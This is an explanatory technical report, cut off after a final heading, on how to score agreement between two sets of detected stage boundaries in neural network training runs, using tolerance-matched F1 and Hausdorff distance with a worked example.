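# Scoring how well two sets of detected training stage boundaries match

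## What is compared when two detectors mark the stages of training

A boundary agreement score measures how well two sets of stage boundaries match for the same neural network training run. Researchers who study how networks learn need such scores because they have several methods for dividing a run into stages, and two methods rarely put the boundaries in the same places.

A network learns by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. A checkpoint is a copy of the network saved at one point in this process. The Pythia language models, for example, were built for research on training. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) describes each run as lasting 143,000 steps and leaving 154 checkpoints: one before training starts, one each at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps. Researchers measure the same quantity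 at each checkpoint, which gives a curve of that quantity over training.

The loss, the network's average prediction error, usually falls smoothly over a training run, but particular abilities can appear within a short stretch of it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, give the example of in-context learning, the ability to use the earlier part of a text to predict what comes later. One measure of it is the loss at the 500th token (a word or piece of a word) minus the loss at the 50th. This difference changes abruptly during training, while the overall loss curve shows only a small bump, so a detector applied to the loss curve could easily miss the change. Barez and colleagues also warn that a change in behaviour and the internal change behind it need not happen at the same time. Two detectors that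 use different curves can therefore divide the run differently even if each is right about its own curve.

A detector is a procedure that takes one or more curves recorded during training and returns the checkpoints at which a new stage begins. Each of these checkpoints is a stage boundary, and all the boundaries that one detector returns for one run form its boundary set. The boundary set divides the run into consecutive segments, and this division is called a segmentation.

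### From a curve to a list of boundaries

Detectors mostly come from changepoint detection, the branch of statistics that finds when a series changes its behaviour. The field began in the 1950s with industrial quality control, according to *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (Truong, Oudre and Vayatis, 2018). The review describes the detectors, which come with a software package called ruptures, and defines scores for comparing the boundaries they return.

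An invented curve has the values 0.1, 0.0, 0.1, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9 at six checkpoints. One simple detector cuts the curve in two where the means before and after the cut differ most. For a cut between the third and fourth checkpoints, the means are about 0.07 and 0.87, a difference of 0.80. The neighbouring cuts give differences of about 0.63 and 0.65, so the detector places the boundary at checkpoint 4. This detector always returns exactly one boundary, but many of the detectors that Truong and colleagues review also choose the number of boundaries. They measure how poorly each segment fits, for instance by the sum of squared deviations from its mean, add a penalty for every boundary, and choose the segmentation with the lowest total. On the same six values, a penalty of 0.1 per boundary again yields the single boundary at checkpoint 4. A penalty of 1 yields none, because the cut reduces the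 sum of squared deviations by only 0.96. A penalty of 0.005 yields a second boundary at checkpoint 5, where the curve rises from 0.8 to 0.9. The number of stages detected therefore depends partly on the penalty that the researcher sets.

Real studies follow the same steps. *The Ignition Index* (2026) applies PELT, a penalised detector, to a curve over 19 checkpoints of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, and requires each segment to contain at least three checkpoints. PELT returns one boundary, at step 256, where the average of the curve rises from 39.57 to 66.02.

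Two detectors can place the boundary at very different steps even when they are given the same measurements. Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, trained a small language model for 30,800 steps and tested it on 67 categories of sentence pairs, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. They measured the gap between the improbability the model assigned to the grammatical sentences and the improbability it assigned to the ungrammatical ones. They then looked for the step where the two separated, using both ruptures and the difference-of-means detector just described, which they call CUSUM. For one category of questions, CUSUM put the boundary at step 2,300 and ruptures put it at step 4,900. For a category about causative verbs, CUSUM put it at step 30,000 and ruptures at step 8,200. Many of the CUSUM boundaries lie at step 350 or beyond step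 20,000, probably because the formula gives a mean over a few checkpoints at the edge of the run as much weight as a mean over all the rest, so a few odd values there can determine the boundary.

Two detectors that cut a training run at identical places can still differ by one checkpoint at every boundary if they number boundaries differently. In this report, a boundary is the first checkpoint of the new stage, as in van den Burg and Williams (2022), *An Evaluation of Change Point Detection Algorithms*. Truong and colleagues instead define a changepoint as the last observation of the old segment, and Manna and colleagues number the cuts in their CUSUM formula the same way.

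The comparison also depends on the unit of distance. Van der Wal and colleagues identify one learning phase between steps 1,000 and 10,000 and another between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The two phases are equally long on a logarithmic axis, but the first spans 9 intervals between saved checkpoints and the second spans 90. A gap of five checkpoints can be 16 steps near the start of a Pythia run and 5,000 steps later on. Distances below are in checkpoints unless a study uses another unit.

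### Accuracy and agreement

Most work on changepoint scores assumes that the true changepoints are known. Truong and colleagues define their scores between a set of true changepoints and a set of estimated ones, and benchmarks supply the true set as labels. For example, *TSB-SEG* (Chavelli, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests 26 algorithms on 592 labelled series from fields such as human activity recognition and industrial monitoring. Such a benchmark measures accuracy, and any difference between the estimated and true changepoints is the detector's error.

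Training runs seldom come with labeled stage boundaries, so Kakati (2026), in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, built a case where the answer was available. Kakati trained image encoders (networks that turn a picture into a list of features) on synthetic pictures generated from three known factors, and measured at each checkpoint how well a simple readout could recover those factors. In nine of ten runs with the default settings, recovery rose and then fell sharply. Kakati then ran three standard changepoint methods on signals that use no labels, such as the loss. Even the best combinations of signal and method, picked with hindsight, raised an alarm within ten epochs (passes of training) of the onset in only 9 of 26 declines. This is a discouraging measure of accuracy, but it still depends on how the onset is defined. Kakati defined it as the first checkpoint after the peak at which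 recovery has lost a fifth of its eventual drop, and settled on this rule after inspecting most of the runs.

When the true boundaries are unknown, comparing two detectors can measure only how well they agree. If one detector marks a boundary that the other lacks, the first may have raised a false alarm, the second may have missed a boundary, or the two curves may really have changed at different times.

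A comparison of how well two detectors agree can easily become a judgment of how accurate one of them is. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) takes its stage boundaries from plateaus of the learning coefficient, an estimate of how freely the parameters can vary without raising the loss, and states that curvature statistics "fail to detect" three of the four. This wording makes the learning coefficient the reference for judging the curvature statistics. Independent evidence about the stages may justify that choice, but comparing the two sets of boundaries does not supply that evidence.

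Researchers who segment text met this problem earlier. People asked to mark where a document changes topic often disagree, partly because some divide it more finely than others. In *Segmentation Similarity and Agreement*, Fournier and Inkpen (2012) therefore argued against trusting a single "true" reference segmentation and proposed a score in which neither side is the reference. They use the word "agreement" more strictly than this report does. They call the raw score similarity, and speak of agreement only after allowing for the matches that chance would produce. This distinction is sound, and chance needs separate treatment.

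A measure of agreement should be symmetric, meaning that the score stays the same when the two sets are swapped. Otherwise, the same comparison can give two different scores, with no reason to report one over the other. A measure of accuracy doesn't need this property, because the true boundaries and the detected ones have different roles. Covering, a score based on the overlap of segments, is asymmetric in its standard form, as Chavelli and colleagues point out. They make it symmetric by computing it in both directions and taking the harmonic mean. Scores designed for accuracy can often be used for agreement too, either unchanged if they are already symmetric or after a similar adjustment. Van den Burg and Williams, whose benchmark rests on human annotations, use the same pair of scores to grade algorithms and to check how consistent the annotators are with one another.

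### A list of events or a partition of the run

There are two ways to read a boundary set, and they lead to different scores. In the event view, the set lists the checkpoints where something changed, such as checkpoints 21 and 51. In the partition view, the set divides the checkpoints into groups, and each boundary marks where one group ends and the next begins. Van den Burg and Williams describe the same distinction as one between classification and clustering.

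The event view treats each checkpoint as either a boundary or not. Because boundaries are rare, the number of checkpoints on which two detectors agree is a poor score. In a run of 100 checkpoints, a detector that returned no boundaries would agree with one that returned three on 97 of them. Event-based scores such as precision, recall and F1 therefore ignore the checkpoints without boundaries and count how many boundaries have a match in the other set. They usually allow a tolerance, which is the largest distance at which two boundaries still match. The Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any boundary to the nearest boundary in the other set, also uses only the boundaries' positions, although van den Burg and Williams list it among the clustering scores.

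The partition view compares segments. Covering, for example, measures how well each segment of one segmentation overlaps with its best match in the other. In *Toward Interpretable Evaluation Measures for Time Series Segmentation*, Chavelli, Boniol and Thomazo (2025) contrast this use of overlap with F1, which treats changepoints as discrete events.

The event view and the partition view give different results even for ordinary differences between detectors. Suppose one detector finds a stage of 30 checkpoints and another adds a boundary inside it. Under the event view, this is one unmatched boundary wherever it falls, unless it is close enough to an existing boundary to compete for a match. Under the partition view, the result depends on where the boundary falls. A boundary in the middle leaves two pieces of 15 checkpoints, neither of which resembles the original stage, while one near the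 end might leave pieces of 28 and 2, the larger of which is almost the whole stage. Now suppose both detectors find the same change, but six checkpoints apart. With a fixed tolerance, the event view counts this as either a full match or no match. Under the partition view, six checkpoints always move from one stage to its neighbour, which hardly affects two stages of 200 checkpoints but badly distorts two stages of 10.

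Whether to treat the boundaries as events or as a partition of training depends on what they are for. A researcher who wants to know whether an ability jumps when an internal structure forms would treat them as events. One who wants to average a measurement over each stage, or describe the network during stage two, would use the partition, and a misplaced boundary then matters in proportion to the number of checkpoints it puts in the wrong stage.

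Some detectors produce the partition first and derive the boundaries from it. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and Saphra (2023) fit a hidden Markov model to statistics of the network's weights. The model represents the run as moves between a small number of unobserved states, and a boundary falls wherever the state changes. A run can leave a state and return to it later, but a set of boundaries doesn't record the return. For example, a recording of somebody walking, running and walking again has two boundaries and three segments but only two states. Scores for boundary sets don't measure whether the third segment resembles the first, so a comparison that depends on this needs scores for labelled states instead.

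### A worked pair

The two boundary sets below are an invented example, small enough to check by hand and used for every score that follows. The example run has 100 checkpoints, numbered from 1. Detector A returns three boundaries and detector B returns four. Checkpoint 1 starts the first segment for both detectors and does not count as a boundary.

| Set | Boundaries | Segments | Lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
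| A | 21, 51, 81 | 1–20, 21–50, 51–80, 81–100 | 20, 30, 30, 20 |
| B | 23, 57, 79, 91 | 1–22, 23–56, 57–78, 79–90, 91–100 | 22, 34, 22, 12, 10 |

Drawn to scale, with one character for every two checkpoints and a bar at each boundary, the two look like this:

```
A  ----------|--------------|--------------|---------
B  -----------|----------------|----------|-----|----
```

The two sets share no checkpoint, but they appear related. A's boundary at 21 is two checkpoints from B's at 23, and A's at 81 is two from B's at 79. A's boundary at 51 and B's at 57 are six apart, which could be one change that A detects early and B detects late, or two separate changes. B's boundary at 91 has no obvious partner. It would be a false alarm if A were the ground truth, or a boundary that A missed if B were. Since neither is, we can say only that B divides the end of the run more finely.

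Before any calculation, readers may find it useful to estimate how well A and B agree, on a scale from 0 to 1, and to decide whether 51 and 57 are the same boundary. The scores in the following sections give different values for the agreement and differ on whether 51 and 57 count as the same boundary.

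## Matching boundaries within a tolerance, and precision, recall and F1

The researcher sets a tolerance, M, which determines whether 51 and 57 count as the same boundary. For a given M, precision, recall and F1 depend only on the number of matches and the size of each set.

### Counting the matches

The count takes three steps:

1. List every pair of boundaries, one from each set, that lie at most M checkpoints apart.
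2. Choose as many pairs from this list as possible without using any boundary twice.
3. Count the chosen pairs.

For the worked pair, step 1 starts from twelve distances:

| | B: 23 | B: 57 | B: 79 | B: 91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 21 | 2 | 36 | 58 | 70 |
| A: 51 | 28 | 6 | 28 | 40 |
| A: 81 | 58 | 24 | 2 | 10 |

At M = 5 the list contains two pairs, 21 with 23 and 81 with 79. They share no boundary, so both count as matches. At M = 6 the list also includes 51 with 57, which makes three matches. At M = 10 it adds 81 with 91, but 81 can match only one of 79 and 91, so the count stays at three.

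Using each boundary only once prevents double counting. Suppose a detector returns boundaries at checkpoints 19, 20, 21, 22 and 23 for a run whose only change is at 21. All five are within five checkpoints of the change, so without this rule they could all count as correct. With the rule, only one matches, and the other four count as errors.

Published definitions of a match differ. In the benchmark of van den Burg and Williams, a true change point counts as found if some detection lies at most M away, and each detection can be matched only once. Truong and colleagues require the distance to be strictly less than M and have no rule against using a detection twice. With M = 6, boundaries at 51 and 57 can match under the first definition but not the second. For whole checkpoints, "less than 6" means the same as "at most 5", so a tolerance copied from one study into another can be off by one.

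The lack of a one-to-one matching rule matters more. Truong and colleagues count the true change points that have a detection nearby, so five detections around one change still count once, but a single detection can count as finding two true change points. They write that precision and recall stay between 0 and 1 as long as M is smaller than the minimum spacing between true change points. The worked pair shows that this condition is too weak. With B as the truth, A as the detections and M = 11, the condition holds because the closest boundaries in B, 79 and 91, are 12 apart. Yet A's boundary at 81 is less than 11 from both of them. All four true boundaries therefore count as found, although A has only three detections, and precision is 4/3. Keeping M at or below half the minimum spacing is enough to prevent this under their definition, while one-to-one matching needs no such condition.

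Counting detections instead of true change points causes the opposite error. In *Hunter*, Fleming, Kołaczkowski and colleagues (2023) present a tool that looks for sudden changes in the speed of software. They score it by counting the detections that have a true change point within M. By that count alone, the five boundaries around checkpoint 21 would all be correct. To prevent this, they mark a true change point as "visited" once a detection has matched it, so that no later detection can match it again.

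Marking points as used, one after another, makes the result depend on the order. A natural order is nearest first, which matches the closest pair, removes both boundaries, and repeats. For example, with the sets {10, 14} and {13, 17} and M = 3, the closest pair is 14 and 13, one checkpoint apart. Removing them leaves 10 and 17, which are seven apart, so nearest-first matching finds only one match. Pairing 10 with 13 and 14 with 17 gives two matches and an F1 of 1 instead of 0.5. Nearest-first matching can't do worse than this, because it always finds at least half of the largest possible number of matches.

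The larger matching pairs 10 with 13 and 14 with 17, even though 13 and 14 are closer together and could be the same boundary. A detector with a constant delay would produce this pattern, since {13, 17} is {10, 14} moved three checkpoints later. We can't tell from the positions alone which explanation is correct, but a researcher who sets M = 3 has already accepted that boundaries three checkpoints apart may be the same. It is also useful in practice that the largest possible number of matches doesn't depend on the order in which a program reads the boundaries.

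Step 2 is a standard computer science problem called maximum bipartite matching. General algorithms exist for it, but a simple sweep is enough here because boundaries lie on a line and share one tolerance. The sweep sorts both sets and compares the earliest unused boundary in each. If the two are at most M apart, it matches them and moves to the next boundary in both sets. If not, it discards the earlier of the two, because everything left in the other set is even further from it. It continues until one set runs out. For {10, 14} and {13, 17}, the sweep matches 10 with 13 and then 14 with 17. For the worked pair at M = 5, it matches 21 with 23, discards 51 and then 57, and matches 81 with 79.

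The sweep finds as many matches as possible. Suppose a best possible matching pairs the earliest boundaries, a and b, with later partners: a with b′ and b with a′. Since a′ is at most M after b, and b′ is no earlier than b, a′ is at most M after b′. Likewise, since b′ is at most M after a, and a′ is no earlier than a, b′ is at most M after a′. So a′ and b′ are also within M of each other, and pairing a with b and a′ with b′ keeps the number of matches the same.

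The sweep finds the right number of matches but doesn't always pair the closest boundaries. With {10} and {8, 11} at M = 3, it matches 10 with 8 even though 11 is nearer. This doesn't affect the scores below, which use only the count. A study that also reports which boundaries match, or how large the delays are, should choose the matching with the smallest total distance among those with the most pairs. All these methods agree when the boundaries within each set are more than 2M apart, because then no boundary has more than one possible partner. In the worked pair the smallest gap is 12, so the methods agree up to M = 5.

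### Precision, recall and F1

Let m be the number of matches, and let |A| and |B| be the number of boundaries in each set. If A is the reference and B is the set being scored, precision is m / |B|, the share of B's boundaries that have a match, and recall is m / |A|, the share of A's boundaries that have a match. At M = 5 in the worked pair, precision is 2/4 = 0.5 and recall is 2/3 ≈ 0.667. At M = 6, precision is 3/4 = 0.75 and recall is 3/3 = 1.

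Either number alone is easy to push up. A detector that returned a boundary at every checkpoint from 2 to 100 would reach a recall of 1 against A, with a precision of 3/99. F1 combines the two through their harmonic mean, which stays close to the smaller value:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For this useless detector F1 is 0.059, while the ordinary average of precision and recall would be 0.515. Replacing precision and recall with their definitions gives a shorter formula:

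F1 = 2m / (|A| + |B|)

In the worked pair, F1 is 4/7 = 0.571 at M = 5 and 6/7 = 0.857 at M = 6. Truong and colleagues give an example with two true change points, three detections and two matches, so precision is 2/3, recall is 1, and F1 is 4/5 by either formula.

F1 suits a comparison in which neither detector is the reference, because swapping the two sets doesn't change it. The swap exchanges precision and recall, but the short formula depends only on m and |A| + |B|, which stay the same. In the Hunter paper, Fleming and colleagues print their formulas for precision and recall with the denominators exchanged, so that precision divides by the number of true change points. Their F1 values are still correct, for the same reason.

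The symmetry requires one-to-one matching, because otherwise m can depend on which set is treated as the truth. Under the definition of Truong and colleagues at M = 11, the worked pair scores 6/7 with A as the truth and 8/7 with B as the truth, although F1 cannot exceed 1. The symmetry also requires equal weights for precision and recall. Van den Burg and Williams give F1 as one case of a general formula in which a parameter β sets how much recall counts relative to precision. With β = 2, which favours recall, the worked pair at M = 5 scores 0.625 with A as the reference and 0.526 with B as the reference. Unequal weights make sense for an alarm system where a missed change is worse than a false alarm, but they have no clear meaning when neither set is the truth.

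Precision and recall are still worth reporting, but under names that don't suggest one detector is correct. At M = 6, all of A's boundaries have a match in B, and 75% of B's have a match in A. Together, these two figures show that B divides the run more finely, which the F1 of 0.857 alone doesn't show.

The sizes of the two sets also limit F1. Since m can't exceed the size of the smaller set, sets of 3 and 4 boundaries can score at most 6/7 = 0.857, which the worked pair already reaches at M = 6. For sets of 3 and 12 the limit is 0.4. A low F1 may therefore mean only that one detector had a lower penalty and returned more boundaries, so a report should give both counts beside the score.

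At M = 5, the boundaries at 51 and 57 are both unmatched, so this near miss of six checkpoints lowers F1 as much as if B had missed one change and returned an unrelated boundary. If detector B had not returned 57, m would still be 2 but B would have only three boundaries, and F1 would rise from 0.571 to 0.667. This is strange, because B would then carry less information about the change near 51. It happens because each pair counts as either a match or nothing.

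Most studies compare detectors on many runs, so they need a way to average the scores. Besbes, Mierzwinski and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Statistical Change Point Detection Techniques for Performance Anomaly Detection at Mozilla*, tested 25 detectors on 174 series of software performance measurements. Mozilla's existing method had an average precision of 99.2%, an average recall of 57.7% and an average F1 of 70.6%. Computing F1 from the average precision and recall gives 73.0% instead, because F1 is not a linear function of the two. A third option is to add up the matches and boundaries over all runs and compute one F1 from the totals, which gives more weight to runs with many boundaries. All three methods are defensible, but they measure slightly different things, so researchers should state which one they used.

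### Choosing the tolerance

Increasing the tolerance M from 5 to 6 raises the F1 of the pair in the worked example by half. The choice of tolerance should therefore be justified before anyone looks at the score, because a value picked afterwards makes the agreement look better than it is.

Many studies take M = 5 from van den Burg and Williams. The margin was meant to allow for annotators who are unsure of the exact position of a change, and their benchmark gives some support for its size. They hid five simulated series among the real ones, and four of these had a known change. Annotators who found the change always placed it within three time steps of the right position. A tolerance of 5 is therefore slightly wider than the errors these annotators made on clear changes.

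But the series in that benchmark range from 15 to 991 observations. A tolerance of 5 accepts 11 positions around each change point, which is about 1% of the longest series and 73% of the shortest. Besbes and colleagues used the same tolerance for Mozilla's measurements, citing earlier work. This makes results easier to compare but doesn't establish how precisely anyone can locate a change in those measurements.

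The other common rule sets M to 1% of the length of the series. Chavelli and colleagues say that choosing the margin is challenging and that researchers often prefer one that depends on length. Their later benchmark, TSB-SEG, uses the 1% rule for series of 240 to 56,251 samples, so its margins range from about 2 to 562 samples.

Neither rule carries over well to training runs, which have few checkpoints:

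| Run | M = 5 accepts | 1% of the checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 19 checkpoints, as in *The Ignition Index* | 11 of 19 positions | less than 1, so exact matches only |
| 100 checkpoints, the worked pair | 11 of 100 | 1 |
| 154 checkpoints, a full Pythia run | 11 of 154 | 1.5, so in practice 1 |

With M = 1, the worked pair has no matches and an F1 of 0, although two of its boundaries are only two checkpoints apart. A tolerance of 1% of the training steps doesn't help much. In a Pythia run that is 1,430 steps, so boundaries at any of the first twelve checkpoints, from step 0 to step 1,000, would match each other. From step 2,000 on, a boundary would match only those at the same checkpoint or the ones next to it. A ratio may be a better tolerance where checkpoints or changes are spread out on a logarithmic scale. For example, two boundaries could match if the later step is at most one and a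 half times the earlier one. The matching procedure stays the same but uses the logarithms of the steps.

A more principled choice is to base the tolerance on how precisely the detectors can locate a boundary. In TSB-SEG, several detectors save time by considering only every fifth sample as a possible boundary. Such a detector can be two samples off because it never considered the right position, so a tolerance below 2 would reject some boundaries that are as close as the detector can get. Smoothing a curve before running the detector blurs the position further. The researcher can also repeat the evaluation at each checkpoint with different test data, run the same detector again, and measure how far its boundaries move. A tolerance smaller than that movement makes little sense, because it would require two different detectors to agree more closely than two runs of the same detector do.

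The length of the stages limits how large M can be. If M reaches half the length of a stage, a boundary in the middle of that stage can match either its beginning or its end, so a match no longer identifies which change the detectors have in common. A detector with a minimum segment length of three checkpoints, such as the one in *The Ignition Index*, could produce stages so short that only M = 1 stays below this limit. In the worked pair, the shortest stage between two boundaries has 12 checkpoints, so M can be at most 5. If the scatter of the detectors is wider than half the shortest stage, no tolerance satisfies both limits, and it is better to merge the short stages or compare the detectors on a coarser question.

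The tolerance can differ before and after a change. *CHASM* (Khamesi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tests online detectors, which read a series as it arrives and raise an alarm when they detect a change. Because these detectors can't respond to a change that hasn't happened yet, an alarm before the change counts as false, however close it is. An alarm up to 50 observations after the change is accepted, on simulated series of 400 observations with one change each.

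This is sensible for accuracy, but it can make F1 depend on which set is the reference. Suppose a boundary must come 0 to 6 checkpoints after the reference boundary. With A as the reference, B's 23 matches A's 21 and B's 57 matches A's 51, so F1 is 0.571. With B as the reference, only A's 81 matches B's 79, and F1 drops to 0.286. Attaching the margins to the detectors fixes this. If detector B uses a running average of past checkpoints and so tends to be late, the rule can be that B's boundary must come 0 to 6 checkpoints after A's, whichever set is the reference. F1 is then the same in both directions, and it tests whether B's boundaries follow A's by 0 to 6 checkpoints.

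Often there is no convincing reason for one exact value, and the best course is to compute F1 for a range of tolerances. Here is the result for the worked pair:

| M | Matches | Share of A matched | Share of B matched | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 to 5 | 2 | 0.667 | 0.5 | 0.571 |
| 6 or more | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.857 |

The curve of F1 against M rises in steps and never falls, because a larger tolerance can only add pairs to the list. Its steps show how far apart the boundaries are. Here two pairs agree to within two checkpoints, a third is six apart, and the fourth boundary in B has no partner at any tolerance because A has only three boundaries. If B had returned {26, 66, 76, 91} instead, the score at M = 5 would still be 0.571. But the curve would stay at 0 up to M = 4 and would not reach 0.857 until M = 15, so the agreement would be clearly worse. Chavelli and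 colleagues make the same criticism with a drawing of two segmentations that both have an F1 of 1, although one has a longer error than the other.

F1 also changes in large steps when there are few boundaries. With 3 boundaries in one set and 4 in the other, F1 can only be 0, 0.286, 0.571 or 0.857. With one boundary in each set, which is common for training runs, F1 is either 0 or 1, and a shift of one sample can switch it between the two, as Chavelli and colleagues point out in TSB-SEG. They add Gaussian F1, which gives partial credit according to distance. Plotting F1 over several tolerances gives some of the same information without a new formula.

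In the Hunter study, Fleming and colleagues ran a speed test on a database and slowed its network at known moments. This gave them 45 series with one, two or four true changes and a measurement every second. They compared Hunter with PELT and with DYNP, a detector that finds the best segmentation for a given number of boundaries. Their main results use a tolerance of 10 seconds, but they also tried others. Hunter's F1 was 0.148 at one second and 0.612 at four seconds. PELT and DYNP scored 0 until the tolerance reached at least three seconds, and DYNP started to catch up with Hunter at 15 seconds.

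DYNP's score rises with the tolerance, which suggests that it responds to many of the changes but places its boundaries several seconds away from them. Some of the rise must come from accidental matches, which become more likely as the tolerance grows. A reader who saw only the scores at one second would conclude that PELT and DYNP don't work on these data, and one who saw only those at 15 seconds might think that DYNP and Hunter were not far apart. Which tolerances matter depends on the use. Fleming and colleagues want to find the exact code change that slowed a program down, so the scores at small tolerances are the important ones for them. A researcher who wants to know whether two stages of training roughly coincide can use larger tolerances.

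### When a detector returns no boundaries

A detector with a high penalty may find no boundaries. Precision then has a zero denominator if the empty set is the one being scored, and recall has a zero denominator if the empty set is the reference. If only one set is empty, the short formula still works and gives an F1 of 0. If both are empty, it becomes 0/0, even though the sets match exactly and both imply that the run has a single stage.

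Van den Burg and Williams avoid the problem by adding a trivial change point at the first observation to every set. The first segment starts there anyway, so the addition doesn't alter the segmentation. Two sets that were empty now contain the same single boundary, so their F1 is 1.

The addition does alter every other score below 1. It contributes one guaranteed match and one boundary to each set, so F1 becomes

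2(m + 1) / (|A| + |B| + 2)

For the worked pair, the score is 6/9 = 0.667 instead of 0.571 at M = 5, and 8/9 = 0.889 instead of 0.857 at M = 6. The increase is 2(1 − F1) / (|A| + |B| + 2), so it is largest when the sets are small and agree poorly. If one detector returns a single boundary and the other returns none, the score is 2/3 = 0.667, the same as for the worked pair at M = 5, where the two detectors agree closely on two boundaries. For the same reason, a detector that never reports a change scores above zero on every series.

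Besbes and colleagues also include the trivial change point, which affects how to read the 99.2% precision for Mozilla's method. When the method raises no alarm on a series, the trivial change point is the only detected boundary, so the series gets perfect precision. The average precision is therefore not the share of the method's alarms that were correct.

The convention of counting a trivial boundary is reasonable for a benchmark in which some series have no change and each must receive a score. For two detectors on training runs, where three or four boundaries are typical, it hides too much disagreement. It is clearer to leave the trivial boundary out, give an F1 of 0 when exactly one set is empty, and report separately how many runs had no boundary from either detector. A study that needs to compare its scores with the benchmark's can report both versions. A reader who finds only one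 score should check which version it is, which may require reading the code. Khamesi and colleagues, for instance, compute precision and recall with the benchmark's own software.

### Several annotators or detectors

Van den Burg and Williams needed to score detected changes against several people's annotations at once. Their benchmark contains simulated series and 37 real ones, such as oil prices, airline passengers and the flow of the Nile. Eight data scientists and machine learning researchers served as annotators, and five of them marked each series. The annotation tool hid the names, dates and values, so that nobody could mark a change in 2008 because they remembered the financial crisis. Before starting, the annotators practised on series with known changes, and those with a low F1 had to repeat the introduction.

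The five annotators often marked different changes, and van den Burg and Williams score a detector against all of them. For precision, they merge all the annotators' change points into one set and compute the share of detections that match a point in it. For recall, they compute the share of each annotator's change points that the detector found, then average these shares over the annotators. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

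The formulas also work with detectors in place of annotators. For example, a third detector, C, that returns {22, 55, 80} for the worked example can be scored against A and B, with M = 5 and no trivial boundary. Each of C's boundaries has a match in the union of A and B, so precision is 1. C finds all three of A's boundaries and three of B's four, so recall is the average of 1 and 0.75, which is 0.875. F1 is 0.933.

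Averaging the shares gives each annotator the same weight. Van den Burg and Williams reject the alternative of dividing all the matches by all the annotated change points, because a detector could then raise its score by matching the annotator who marked the most. Suppose one annotator marks a single change point and another marks nine different ones. A detector that returns only the nine has a recall of 0.9 if the matches are pooled and 0.5 if the shares are averaged.

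The union makes precision lenient, since another annotator can add change points to it but never remove any. If one annotator marks every small wobble, almost any detection will match. Van den Burg and Williams score each annotator against the other four and find a median F1 of about 0.9, which they note is high partly because of the tolerance and partly because precision uses the union.

A mean F1 can hide disagreement about individual changes, as the Mozilla data show. Eleven performance engineers annotated the 174 series, and Besbes and colleagues scored each engineer's annotations against the others' in the same way. The mean F1 was 0.76, but only 24% of the 5,781 marked changes were unanimous, meaning that every other annotator of the same series had marked a change within five points. For 22%, no other annotator had. Agreement was lower on the series that the engineers rated as difficult.

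For a group of detectors with no reference among them, computing ordinary F1 for every pair is simpler and stricter than using the union formulas. For the three detectors above at M = 5, F1 is 1 for A and C, 0.857 for B and C, and 0.571 for A and B. The union formulas give A a score of 0.857 against B and C together, whereas the average of its two pairwise scores is 0.786. Unlike the combined score, the pairwise scores also show which detectors disagree.

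Matching within a tolerance is not transitive. C's boundary at 55 matches both 51 and 57, but 51 and 57 don't match each other. A chain of boundaries, each close to the next, can therefore stretch over a long part of the run. Grouping boundaries from many detectors into shared transitions requires a limit on the width of the whole group, not just on the distance between neighbours.

Besbes and colleagues also combined detectors by voting. In their illustrative example, a change counts if at least two detectors mark it within five points of each other, and its position is the average of the positions they marked. Applied to A and B, this rule gives the boundary set {22, 80} at M = 5 and {22, 54, 80} at M = 6. At Mozilla, voting improved F1 against the engineers' annotations by 11% over the existing method. That gain is meaningful because the engineers had no part in the vote. Scoring A or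 B against {22, 80} would trivially give a high F1, because the set consists of averages of their own boundaries.

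## Hausdorff distance and other scores that depend on how far off a boundary is

F1 with a tolerance of M checkpoints scores a gap of one checkpoint the same as a gap of M, and counts any wider gap as a miss. Other scores use the distance itself. The simplest is the Hausdorff distance, which needs no tolerance.

### The two directed distances

For each boundary in A, take the distance to the nearest boundary in B. The largest of these is the directed distance from A to B:

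d(A → B) = max over a in A of ( min over b in B of |a − b| )

The directed distance from B to A starts from B's boundaries instead. The Hausdorff distance is the larger of the two. For the worked pair:

| | From A to B | From B to A |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest distances | 2, 6, 2 | 2, 6, 2, 10 |
| Largest (directed distance) | 6 | 10 |
| Mean | 3.33 | 5 |
| Median | 2 | 4 |

The Hausdorff distance is 10, set by B's boundary at 91, whose nearest neighbour in A is 81. Without that boundary, the distance would be 6. If A is the reference, a boundary that B misses raises the distance from A to B, and an extra boundary in B raises the distance from B to A. The two directions therefore correspond roughly to recall and precision.

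Several boundaries can share the same nearest neighbour, which one-to-one matching doesn't allow. For example, 81 is the nearest boundary in A to both 79 and 91. A detector that returns 19, 20, 21, 22 and 23 for a single change at 21 therefore has a Hausdorff distance of only 2 from the truth, although four of its five boundaries are redundant. Its F1 at M = 5 is 0.333.

### Why theorists use it and a benchmark left it out

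Truong and colleagues use the Hausdorff distance to define consistency, the property that a detector finds the right changes given enough data. A detector is consistent if, as the number of samples T grows, the probability that it returns the correct number of changes approaches 1 and the Hausdorff distance between the detected and true changes, divided by T, approaches 0. A larger T here means finer sampling of the same process, as if a researcher saved checkpoints more often during the same run.

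The division by T matters because the error in samples generally doesn't shrink to zero, even for simple models. An error of 5 samples in 100 could become 20 in 1,000, which is more samples but a smaller fraction of the run. A maximum suits this kind of theorem because if the largest error shrinks to zero, all the others do too. The separate condition on the number of changes is necessary because the distance can shrink to zero even when several detections cluster around each true change.

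The Hausdorff distance also obeys the triangle inequality: for any third set C, the distance between A and B is at most the distance from A to C plus the distance from C to B. This is useful when nobody knows the true boundaries. If C is the true set, then at least one of A and B must be 5 or more from C, since A and B are 10 apart. The argument assumes that both detectors are meant to find the same changes, which may be false if they use different curves. A small distance between A and B doesn't show that either is accurate, because both could be far from C.

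Van den Burg and Williams left the Hausdorff distance out of their benchmark because a maximum can obscure how methods with many false positives perform. Suppose detector B in the worked pair also returned boundaries at 31, 41, 61 and 71. Each is exactly 10 checkpoints from the nearest boundary in A, so the Hausdorff distance stays at 10, while F1 at M = 6 falls from 0.857 to 0.545. A maximum can also give too much weight to a single false positive. A detector that finds all three of A's boundaries exactly but adds a stray one at 97 has a Hausdorff distance of 16 from A, worse than B's 10.

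### Reporting more than the maximum

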